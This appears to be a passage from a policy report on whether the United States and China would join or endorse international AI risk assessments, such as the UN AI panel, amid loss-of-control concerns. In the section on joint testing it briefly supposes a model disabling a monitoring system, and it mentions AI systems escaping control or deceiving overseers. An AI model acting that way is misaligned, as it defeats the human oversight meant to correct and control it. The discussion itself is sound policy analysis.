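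The US government has its own sources, but much of what it learns will be secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The European Union, by contrast, publishes its criteria for sorting AI systems into risk tiers, as the law firm Cooley notes in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

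Under the same order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the developers themselves may learn little about how the government evaluated their models. Experts writing an international assessment would presumably learn less.

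The results might not help them much with loss of control in any case. The classified benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, and Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives no purpose for the early access beyond deciding whether a model is covered. An AI system's hacking skill affects whether it could escape human control, but a hacking test does not show whether the system deceives the people overseeing it.

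CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, may know more about that. In May it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, and it has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. It is unclear whether the new order will contribute to this work or run alongside it.

| Evidence | Who controls it | Would US participation open it to an assessment? |
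|---|---|---|
| Published tests and company safety reports | Anyone can read them | They are already open |
| Companies' internal research data | The companies | Only if the companies agreed |
| CAISI's tests before release | CAISI and the companies | Perhaps, within the terms of their agreements |
| Classified cyber benchmarks | The NSA and other agencies | Only if Washington released or summarised them |

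Joining an assessment would thus do little by itself to give its writers access to unpublished evidence. The most useful effect might be informal advice. Both American advisers to the Safety Report came from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. An official who knew of unpublished test results might have been able to warn the writers that a claim was out of date, even if unable to explain why. A government that joined willingly could also encourage companies to share more.

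It is hard to judge whether the American absence has already made companies less forthcoming. Large American developers reviewed the second Safety Report, but the United States was probably still on the report's advisory panel for much of the drafting, so the third edition will be a better test.

### A text for officials to use

An official who wants to act on a risk can cite an approved summary without having to defend the people who wrote it. Members of Congress can quote the UN AI panel too, but their opponents can reply that the United States voted against it, which may be effective in a hearing even though it has nothing to do with the evidence.

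The administration can act without an international text, as it did when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a month before the panel published its first report. A US-endorsed finding would be more useful to lower-level officials, who may need permission to treat a contested risk as real.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is useful to many other governments despite the American vote against the panel. According to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their officials can read the executive summary in any of the UN's six official languages, according to the report's web page.

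Byrne's exchange with Anthropic shows how far a legislator can get with a finding that no government has endorsed. In his reply of 4 December, Byrne (2026) reminded the company that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and had called them serious. He accepted that it might have good reasons not to publish the redacted material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Because Anthropic had accepted the findings, he could ask for the evidence behind them without first arguing that they were right, much as a diplomat can when a government has accepted a finding.

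### One sentence under four kinds of endorsement

The executive summary of the UN AI panel's report includes the sentence "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." This is currently an expert finding. The table compares what critics could hold against three governments if the sentence had a different status. It assumes that China and the United Kingdom take part in each case, and the row on named backing also assumes that the sentence appears in the International AI Safety Report.

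| Status of the sentence | US, if it takes part | US, if it stays out | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert finding | At most, support for the panel | Nothing | Its vote to appoint the panel | Nothing in the text |
| Named backing | Support for the report, but not for this sentence | Only its place on earlier advisory panels | An academic it nominated commented on drafts | It commissioned the report, and a minister praised it |
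| Approved summary | Its delegates accepted that the evidence supports the sentence | It chose not to object when it could have | Its delegates accepted the sentence | Its delegates accepted the sentence |
| Joint statement | Its leaders said so themselves | Its refusal to sign | Its leaders said so, though few people at home could press them on it | Its leaders said so, and Parliament could press them on it |

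The biggest change comes between backing a report by name and approving its summary, because approval is what first makes governments answerable for the wording. A government might, for example, approve a sentence saying that no reliable method exists for controlling autonomous AI systems, then later let one run part of its electricity grid with little human oversight. Critics could ask which method of control it was relying on. The government could answer that methods had improved since then, or that the benefits justified the risk, but it could not easily claim that reliable methods had existed all along.

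Governments would probably not approve the sentence as it stands. In a later chapter, the panel writes that the same methods "remain underdeveloped", which is a weaker claim because an underdeveloped method exists. In an IPCC-style session, a delegation could propose using "underdeveloped" instead, and the scientists would have little reason to refuse.

An approval session would leave everyone with one wording, probably a mild one. Without it, several versions remain in circulation. Business Standard (2026) quoted Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". His statement goes further than either sentence in the report, because a system can escape control without causing a catastrophe. A government that wants to play down the risk can quote "underdeveloped", and a campaigner can quote Bengio.

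### The case for an unsigned finding

An AI finding can be true and useful without American endorsement. If nobody can reliably control highly autonomous AI, that is true whether or not the United States accepts it. An engineer deciding how much freedom to give an AI agent needs to know how such agents behave, which a list of governments does not show. Much of the relevant evidence also still comes from tests of American models, as it did in the second International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues.

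Approval also takes time, a serious drawback in a field where evidence goes out of date within months. By the time delegates agreed on the word "underdeveloped", developers might already have replaced the systems it described. Delegates can also remove findings altogether during approval, as they did from the IPCC's 2014 summary, and a hostile American delegation would make that more likely.

These are good reasons to keep the existing expert reports independent of government approval, especially for readers who mainly want to understand the technology. But they do not address what the United States and China know about each other. To improve that knowledge, a mild statement that both governments had accepted would be more useful than a strong one from 40 experts, even though the governments would learn less about AI from it.

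## Whether the United States would join a government-approved AI assessment

Under President Trump, the United States is very unlikely to approve a UN assessment of AI line by line. But it has signed several AI texts since 2025, including one that China also signed, and has opened talks with China on AI's risks. Its response to a new proposal will depend mainly on who convenes the work and whether American officials can negotiate the wording.

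### The official objections

The fullest public account of the US position is a speech that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave at India's AI summit in February 2026. He told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He had taken the same position at the UN Security Council the previous September.

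His main argument was that AI governance must serve particular people and therefore has to be local. He said governments that put their own people first need not join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

An IPCC-style summary fits neither description well, because approving one is more than symbolic but does not oblige a government to act. Kratsios did not discuss scientific assessment, so an official who wanted the United States to join one could argue that his objection does not apply.

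Kratsios's complaint about fear would be harder to address. He said that too many international forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", and gave the UN's Global Dialogue as his example, months before it held its first session. He warned that fear could lead countries to neglect AI, as he believes it led them to neglect nuclear power for decades. He also called climate and equity "risk-focused obsessions" that serve as excuses for central control. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had used similar language six weeks earlier to justify leaving the IPCC and 65 other bodies. If officials already associate AI safety with climate policy, an AI assessment modeled on the IPCC is probably the kind they are least likely to join.

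Kratsios also promoted American products, announcing new financing programmes and a volunteer corps to help other countries adopt what he called the American AI stack. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. If a US delegation accepted the UN AI panel's sentence about the lack of reliable methods of control, it would be conceding a weakness in technology its own government helps to export. Foreign customers might interpret it that way, though Kratsios did not make the connection himself.

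He objected to international bodies doing this work and to making risk its main subject, but he did not reject all work on safety. He named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to AI adoption in the United States, and announced an industry-led initiative on standards for secure AI agents.

### Who decides in Washington

No single department handles international AI policy. The State Department manages relations with the UN, and its diplomats voted against the UN AI panel. It also coordinates Pax Silica, a US initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Kratsios's office provided the head of the delegation in Delhi and the speaker at the Global Dialogue in Geneva.

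The Commerce Department includes both CAISI and the bureau that restricts chip exports to China.

The Treasury has a larger role in AI policy than its usual responsibilities would suggest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks with China, and Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of early access to new models. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order gave NIST, which includes CAISI, only a consultative role.

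The White House's National Security Council coordinates departments on foreign and security policy. It would normally settle a disagreement between them about an international text, but its role in the decisions on AI is not public. Trump has been closely involved in the talks with China. Bessent said he had set up the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

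This division of labour affects which texts the United States might endorse. A UN summary would go to the State Department and Kratsios's office, which have both publicly attacked the UN's work on AI. A joint test result would go mainly to Commerce, and a statement with China would go to the Treasury. Neither department has campaigned against international work on AI in the same way.

### The American record since 2025

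| Date | Text or talks | Convener | Content | US response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | France, with India | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused to sign |
| August 2025 | Resolution on the UN AI panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | Terms for both | Let it pass without a vote |
| December 2025 | Meeting of government AI testing bodies | CAISI, as host | Measuring and testing AI | Hosted |
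| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | Britain | Expert review of capabilities and risks | Declined to back it |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN AI panel | UN General Assembly | List of 40 experts | Voted against |
| February 2026 | Delhi Declaration | India | General aims for AI | Signed, as did China |
| June 2026 | G7 declaration on children online | France | Safer digital services, including AI | Adopted with other G7 leaders |
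| June 2026 | Pax Silica joint statement | US State Department | Pro-growth approach to AI | Signed with 34 others |
| July 2026 | Global Dialogue | United Nations | Discussion of AI governance | Sent a working-level speaker |
| September 2026 | SI Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Talks on risks and benefits; warnings of incidents | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions | Announced it without a text |

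The Paris statement came three weeks after Trump took office. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. In Delhi a year later, Kratsios described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Yet the statement focused on access, inclusion and sustainability, and contained little about the dangers of advanced AI. Britain said it declined to sign partly because the statement did not adequately address national security.

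In February 2026, the United States declined to back the Safety Report, voted against the UN AI panel and signed the Delhi Declaration. Kratsios, who led the US delegation to the Delhi summit, rejected global governance in his speech there, so the administration evidently saw no conflict between that position and signing. The declaration is not binding and gives no expert body a basis for telling a government that it is wrong about the evidence. American officials will therefore sign a general AI text at a meeting convened by another country, even if China signs too, but their signature is little evidence of their view of loss of control.

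The G7 declaration is more surprising. At their June summit in Évian, France, G7 leaders called for age-appropriate AI systems, products designed to be safe from the start and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child abuse. They also supported replacing isolated national rules with a harmonised framework among advanced economies, according to Tanner and colleagues. That comes close to the kind of international coordination that Kratsios had rejected in Delhi. But they left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers.

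The United States found it easier to work through Pax Silica because it had convened the group itself. At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, it signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" with 34 other countries. Pax Silica's separate founding declaration reached 24 signatories at the same meeting. China has signed neither document, and the joint statement promotes growth instead of assessing risks.

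Of the US government's work with other countries on AI, CAISI's comes closest to endorsing evidence. It belongs to a network of government testing bodies formed in November 2024, under President Biden, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test, of a Meta model. The American and British institutes also published joint results from their pre-release tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models.

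The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 but kept it in the network. When two government bodies publish the same test result, it is close to a jointly endorsed finding, although it applies only to a particular model under particular conditions.

### What the United States agreed with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The two countries had held one earlier round, in Geneva in 2024. Former US officials supported a return to talks partly because Washington could learn more about China's progress and vulnerabilities from them. That motive gives the United States a reason to listen carefully, but not necessarily to agree on anything.

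Chinese and US officials first discussed AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was an odd setting because the Board of Trade that the two governments created in May appeared to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room", in the words of the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*. The AI talks took place in the wider trade consultations rather than in the Board.

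The United States and China also considered a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust, commercial rivalry and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles. Experts still saw room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and established what the Americans call the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and the Chinese call the AI Dialogue. They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Both governments said the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council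 promised it "in November 2026".

The two governments also had a small disagreement over the name. The White House said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own announcement. One government's account of an agreement is therefore weak evidence that the other has accepted the same words.

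These announcements show that American and Chinese officials can agree on almost the same wording about AI. But the announcements only set up talks and a channel, and neither government committed itself to any statement about how AI systems behave or whether people can control them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

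#### Whether the dialogue met in November

On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks were still due a week later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

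Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. No separate session of the dialogue is known to have taken place that month, and neither government is known to have published testing methods or anything else from such a session. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the promised exchange.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Without a definition or a list of the guardrails, readers cannot tell what either government accepted.

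#### The understanding on military AI

The next day, Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he described an agreement that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second version is much narrower, because it would let AI make many smaller decisions alone.

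The Chinese account also differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. It mentions no agreement on military AI and no remark by Trump on the subject. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

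Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but the two governments have not published the same words, so the understanding is not yet a joint statement. By comparison, in November 2024 both governments reported that Biden and Xi had agreed people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if the two governments did publish the new understanding in the same words, it would be a rule about how to use AI, not a finding about what AI does.

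The same day in Shenzhen, Trump did agree to a joint text with China, though on other subjects. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of a declaration with Xi and Vladimir Putin that covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

The three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first issued in 1985. It combines a judgement with a rule that follows from it. A similar sentence on AI might be that nobody can yet reliably control highly autonomous systems, so people must remain in command of them. American and Chinese leaders have come close to stating this rule in separate remarks, but they have not jointly accepted the judgement behind it.

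### Three explanations for the American choices

Hostility to the UN explains the US vote against the panel, but not why the United States refused the Paris statement or took its name off the Safety Report, neither of which was a UN initiative. Such hostility is also hard to reconcile with US attendance at the Global Dialogue and the decision to let the August 2025 resolution pass. In December 2025, the United States let the General Assembly adopt by consensus another text on digital policy, a review of the World Summit on the Information Society.

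The United States seems to object to the scope of the UN's work. In Shenzhen, it joined China and Russia in committing to reform the UN to conform to its "fundamental mission of international peace and security". American diplomats had made the same argument against the AI panel in February.

The administration will discuss AI risks in settings it has chosen, but it is more reluctant to let an independent group describe them. The SI Dialogue, the incident channel, CAISI's tests and the G7 declaration all start from the premise that AI can do harm, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of findings about risk. Such a dislike fits Kratsios's speech and may help explain the decision on the Safety Report. But it explains the Paris refusal poorly, and it cannot explain the UN vote, because the panel had not yet made any findings.

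The United States accepted the texts of the Delhi summit, which India convened, and the G7 summit, which France convened. American officials could negotiate both texts, even though another government was in charge. A general objection to texts that others draft would explain the US response to the Safety Report and the panel, and its comfort with Pax Silica, but not its acceptance of these two texts.

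However, negotiation alone does not secure US support. Governments also negotiated the Paris statement, and the United States left the IPCC even though it could have bargained over every line of a summary. The record makes more sense if the administration also avoids strengthening permanent bodies that might later claim authority over AI. The Delhi, G7, Pax Silica and Chinese texts created no such body. The testing network is permanent, but its members are government offices, and CAISI helps decide what it works on.

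Two rows still do not fit the explanation: the Paris statement, which created no authority, and the August 2025 resolution, which created two UN forums. They may be exceptions because both date from the administration's first seven months, when it was still working out its approach to AI diplomacy. The explanation also rests on 11 cases that are not all independent.

If this reading is right, the United States would object most to the permanent plenary in an IPCC for AI, and less to line-by-line approval. It would be more likely to join a single assessment commissioned by a group of governments and run by a body that disbanded afterwards, because it could bargain over the summary without giving a new institution lasting status.

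### How likely the United States is to join

The estimates below cover the rest of Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. They are rough judgements, because the record is short and the president can change policy quickly.

| Kind of text | Chance that the US joins | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| UN-approved summary | Under 5% | A US delegation lets the summary pass line by line |
| Summit-backed report | About 25% | The US nominates an adviser to the Safety Report or a successor |
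| Joint technical test result | About 65% with an ally, 5% with China | CAISI and a foreign government body publish the same result |
| Bilateral statement with China | About 50% on a principle, 10% on a finding | Both governments publish the same words |

The United States is least likely to join a UN summary because that would require several unlikely steps. Governments would first have to give themselves power over the text of the UN AI panel's reports, or create a new process. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms from September 2027, which leaves little time to negotiate rules and approve a summary before Trump leaves office. The United States would then have to attend and accept the result, but it might object at the last minute, as it did to UNEP's environmental report in 2025.

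Joining a summit-backed report requires much less of a government than joining a government-approved assessment. The United States would only have to nominate another adviser to the International AI Safety Report, as the Trump administration apparently did in 2025. The United States also signed the Delhi Declaration after withholding its name from the report's second edition, so it has not rejected summit diplomacy altogether. But officials left the panel so recently that they would need a reason to return, and they would have no more control over the text than before.

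Joint testing is the most likely way for the United States to take part. CAISI has the technical staff and an existing network, and officials can present its work as a way of setting standards for American technology. Joint testing would also let governments avoid the question of how AI should be governed. For example, American and British testers could report how often a model disabled a monitoring system without agreeing on whether that behaviour could lead to a loss of control.

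Secrecy is the main obstacle to publishing such results. Under Executive Order 14409, the process for deciding which models count as covered frontier models is classified, and companies can withhold important evidence. A joint result with China is also much less likely than one with an ally, because the most useful tests would show each government what the other can measure, and Chinese developers would be reluctant to let CAISI examine their strongest unreleased models. The dialogue is more likely to produce an exchange of methods. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports plans to share methods, but two governments can use the same method without endorsing a common result.

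The United States and China are about as likely as not to agree on a shared principle for AI. Bessent wants human judgement in command of AI, and Xi wants AI under human control, so their officials would have little difficulty wording one. Trump and Xi could adopt it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again, or include it in the action plan for the relationship that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up.

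An agreed finding would be harder to reach because it could affect competition. If the United States accepted that nobody can reliably control the most autonomous systems, critics at home would ask why American companies are still racing to build them. Bessent gave one likely answer after the Shenzhen summit, when he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips days before the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained.

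### What could change the American position

Concern about AI rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, and prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation in the weeks before the Washington summit. Trump agreed to the incident channel at the summit but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Asked about regulating advanced AI, he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Public concern may have helped the talks with China, but it had not yet changed Trump's view of regulation.

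Some of the pressure now comes from AI companies. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Kratsios had made a similar argument in Delhi.

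This objection could also apply to an international assessment that relies on evidence from the largest companies. But a law like the one Amodei proposes would give the government better evidence of its own, and officials might find it easier to endorse findings they could check.

Congress could add to the pressure. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, according to a France 24 report cited in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). From January 2027, they can hold hearings on the Safety Report and ask officials why they declined to back it. They could also try to increase CAISI's funding or require it to publish more of its results, though Trump could veto a bill. It would still be hard for Congress to make a president instruct diplomats to accept particular wording.

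The most concrete opportunity for a joint text is Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact". On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek the compact, which would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, whose members negotiate its joint texts. The US government is not known to have responded.

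Judging by its past conduct, the United States would find human oversight the easiest part of the compact to accept and independent checks the hardest. Negotiators might gain its support by weakening the language on checks or by assigning the checks to national bodies such as CAISI. The compact would still be a set of principles, but Britain could make it more useful as a joint statement about evidence by proposing an opening sentence that says reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI do not yet exist. Adding that sentence would make the compact harder to negotiate, but the G20 would not need a new scientific body to do it.

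A serious AI incident could change American policy faster than any of these efforts. If one government used the new channel to warn the other, both would have reason to find out what had happened, and they might eventually publish some of the same facts. It is equally possible that they would blame each other, especially if they suspected a cyberattack. The governments have not said what kind of incident would justify a warning, so it is uncertain whether either would send one.

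Without asking the Senate, a president who takes office in January 2029 could nominate an adviser to the Safety Report within weeks and send a delegation to any approval session. A Democrat would be more likely to do so, but a Republican who worried about losing control of AI might too. But by then, other governments may have rewritten the UN AI panel's terms without much American help.

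## What China could do with an assessment the United States has not joined

China will have a say in any new terms for the UN AI panel. It voted to appoint the panel's members in February 2026 and stayed on the list of countries behind the International AI Safety Report. It is also the only country whose AI developers come close to matching American ones. The American absence gives Chinese diplomats more room to influence both assessments, but neither assessment lets a government write or block a finding. China can therefore shape the panel's agenda and benefit from its prestige more easily than it can change the panel's text.

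### What Chinese officials have said

After the General Assembly's vote in February, China's representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use AI. The representative also wanted the panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

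The Group of 77, which issues joint statements with China at the UN, set out similar priorities at greater length in its statement that day. It asked for technology transfer, affordable finance and access to data, and wanted AI rules to respect national sovereignty. It expected the panel to assess risks as well as opportunities but did not mention loss of control.

China's domestic documents are more direct on that subject. In September 2025, China's most influential AI standards body published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. China Daily (2025) reports that the new version added a principle on preventing loss of control. It also quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial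 Intelligence Laboratory, who wrote that the main aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Wang wrote that the framework should also protect humanity's long-term survival. His commentary appeared on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, so it probably reflects official thinking.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). He acknowledged the UN's important role but did not mention its scientific panel, which had published its first report 16 days earlier.

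Xi made the same point about human control at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi repeated it in Shenzhen in November, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. But Xi's emphasis depends on his audience. Addressing Asia-Pacific leaders the same day, he called AI an engine of growth and urged them to encourage its broad application (Xi, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026).

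All of these remarks describe what governments should aim for, and a government can promise to keep AI under human control while believing that it already knows how. No Chinese leader is known to have accepted the UN AI panel's finding that reliable methods of control are lacking.

### Sincere concern or strategic positioning

Specialists on China disagree about how to interpret Xi's speech. Several contributed to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum published at Stanford University.

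Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, comes closest to the view that the concern is real. She writes that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem while their own models lagged behind. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, she sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". But she also points out that China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign audiences' worries, especially in markets where Chinese and American companies compete. She leaves open whether words will lead to action.

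Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects China to take some action at home, including more testing of models before release. But she thinks its diplomacy is competing with the United States for influence over AI governance and trying to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, likewise thinks Beijing is openly seeking friends outside the West.

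Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, notes that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy but can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. As far as Arcesati knows, Xi had not explicitly referred to loss of control over AI before, though in January he gave a similar warning about future technologies in general. She still finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry, as many AI safety researchers do, that a system might pursue aims its developers never intended. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

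The two readings are compatible, because a government can be worried about a risk and also see an advantage in talking about it. Decisions that required China to give something up would be better evidence of its motives than speeches are. For example, China could restrict its most capable open models, although Arcesati notes that it might also do so to stop know-how leaking abroad. Publishing results that embarrassed Chinese developers would be harder to explain as positioning.

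### Steering the panel towards development

China's most promising use of the UN AI panel is to draw its attention towards access and development. China has plenty of support for this, since governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva meeting and the Group of 77 makes up a large majority of the General Assembly. Secretary-General António Guterres has also presented the panel as a way for countries to take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

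China also has two nationals on the panel: Song Haitao, dean of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*). Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and, according to newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*, was among the first to propose treating computing as a public service. He might therefore favour more attention to access without any prompting from Beijing. Both men serve in a personal capacity, and two members out of 40 cannot set the agenda alone.

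The panel's members choose their own subjects. They have assigned capacity-building to one of their seven working groups, along with management practices and reliability. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's planned shorter briefs will cover the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. None of these focuses mainly on development, so China's request in February had not obviously changed the programme by the summer.

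China might gain more influence by helping to fund the panel. In June, co-chair Yoshua Bengio asked governments to keep paying for the panel's in-person meetings (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary*, 2026). China was not among the donors named in the panel's first report. In November, Xi promised $20 million for Asia-Pacific economic cooperation, but he is not known to have offered the panel anything. A Chinese contribution could pay for work on access that members already wanted to do, but it would also give critics another reason to question the panel's independence.

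A panel with 40 members can do more work on development without doing less on loss of control, and many developing countries would need outside help to test an AI agent before using it in a hospital or a power grid. The greater danger for the safety findings is that diplomats will spend their limited time on other parts of the report. If governments discuss only access at the second session of the Global Dialogue in New York next May, they will have no occasion to say whether they accept the panel's findings on loss of control.

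### Gaining standing as the power that stayed

Washington has made it easier for China to present itself as a defender of international cooperation on AI. In his July speech, Xi said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He recalled that the General Assembly had adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, and promised to give 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

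The conference brought together representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Costigan argues that officials in Washington may dismiss Xi's language about inclusion, but that it probably carries more weight in countries without leading AI developers.

However, the European Union and many American allies also welcomed the UN panel. Spain helped negotiate its founding resolution and hosted its first in-person meeting. A developing country that wants independent advice on AI can therefore credit several governments for it, and European countries have little reason to credit China.

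Costigan adds that China's claim to belong to the developing world becomes less convincing as its economic power grows. If Chinese officials praise an independent panel and it then criticises Chinese models, they will also have to accept the criticism or lose some of the standing they gained by supporting the panel.

### Citing the findings against Washington

Chinese diplomats could cite the panel's findings on the American lead in computing power and on dependence on foreign models to argue that American restrictions on chip exports keep AI in too few hands. Xi asked other governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but those restrictions are the obvious target.

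China has shown little sign so far of using the report in this way. Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the launch in July and quoted Bengio's warning of catastrophic harm. It did not mention the American share of computing power or the American vote against the panel. One news story is weak evidence, but a state agency trying to embarrass Washington could easily have included both. At the White House in September, Xi asked for cooperation and said the two countries should not guard against each other.

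Using the findings would also be uncomfortable for China. It ranks second in computing power, so a complaint about concentration applies to it as well. Schaefer thinks China sees its popular open models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, which is close to what the panel warns against. The panel also makes no exception for Chinese systems in its findings on control. If China quoted the report, American officials could reply that they never accepted the panel's authority, and they would not have to say anything more.

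### Accepting a statement on risk

It would be more valuable for China to publicly accept a finding about loss of control. It could do this without waiting for a new institution. At the Global Dialogue's second session, a Chinese minister could quote the panel's sentence that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, and say that the Chinese government agrees. If another government said the same, the finding would be jointly endorsed in a modest sense, although neither government would have negotiated the wording with the scientists.

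China's existing statements already point in this direction. It joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and its domestic framework treats loss of control as a risk to manage. Participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that Chinese AI law uses the risk categories in the international safety reports, and that officials are using them to track risks.

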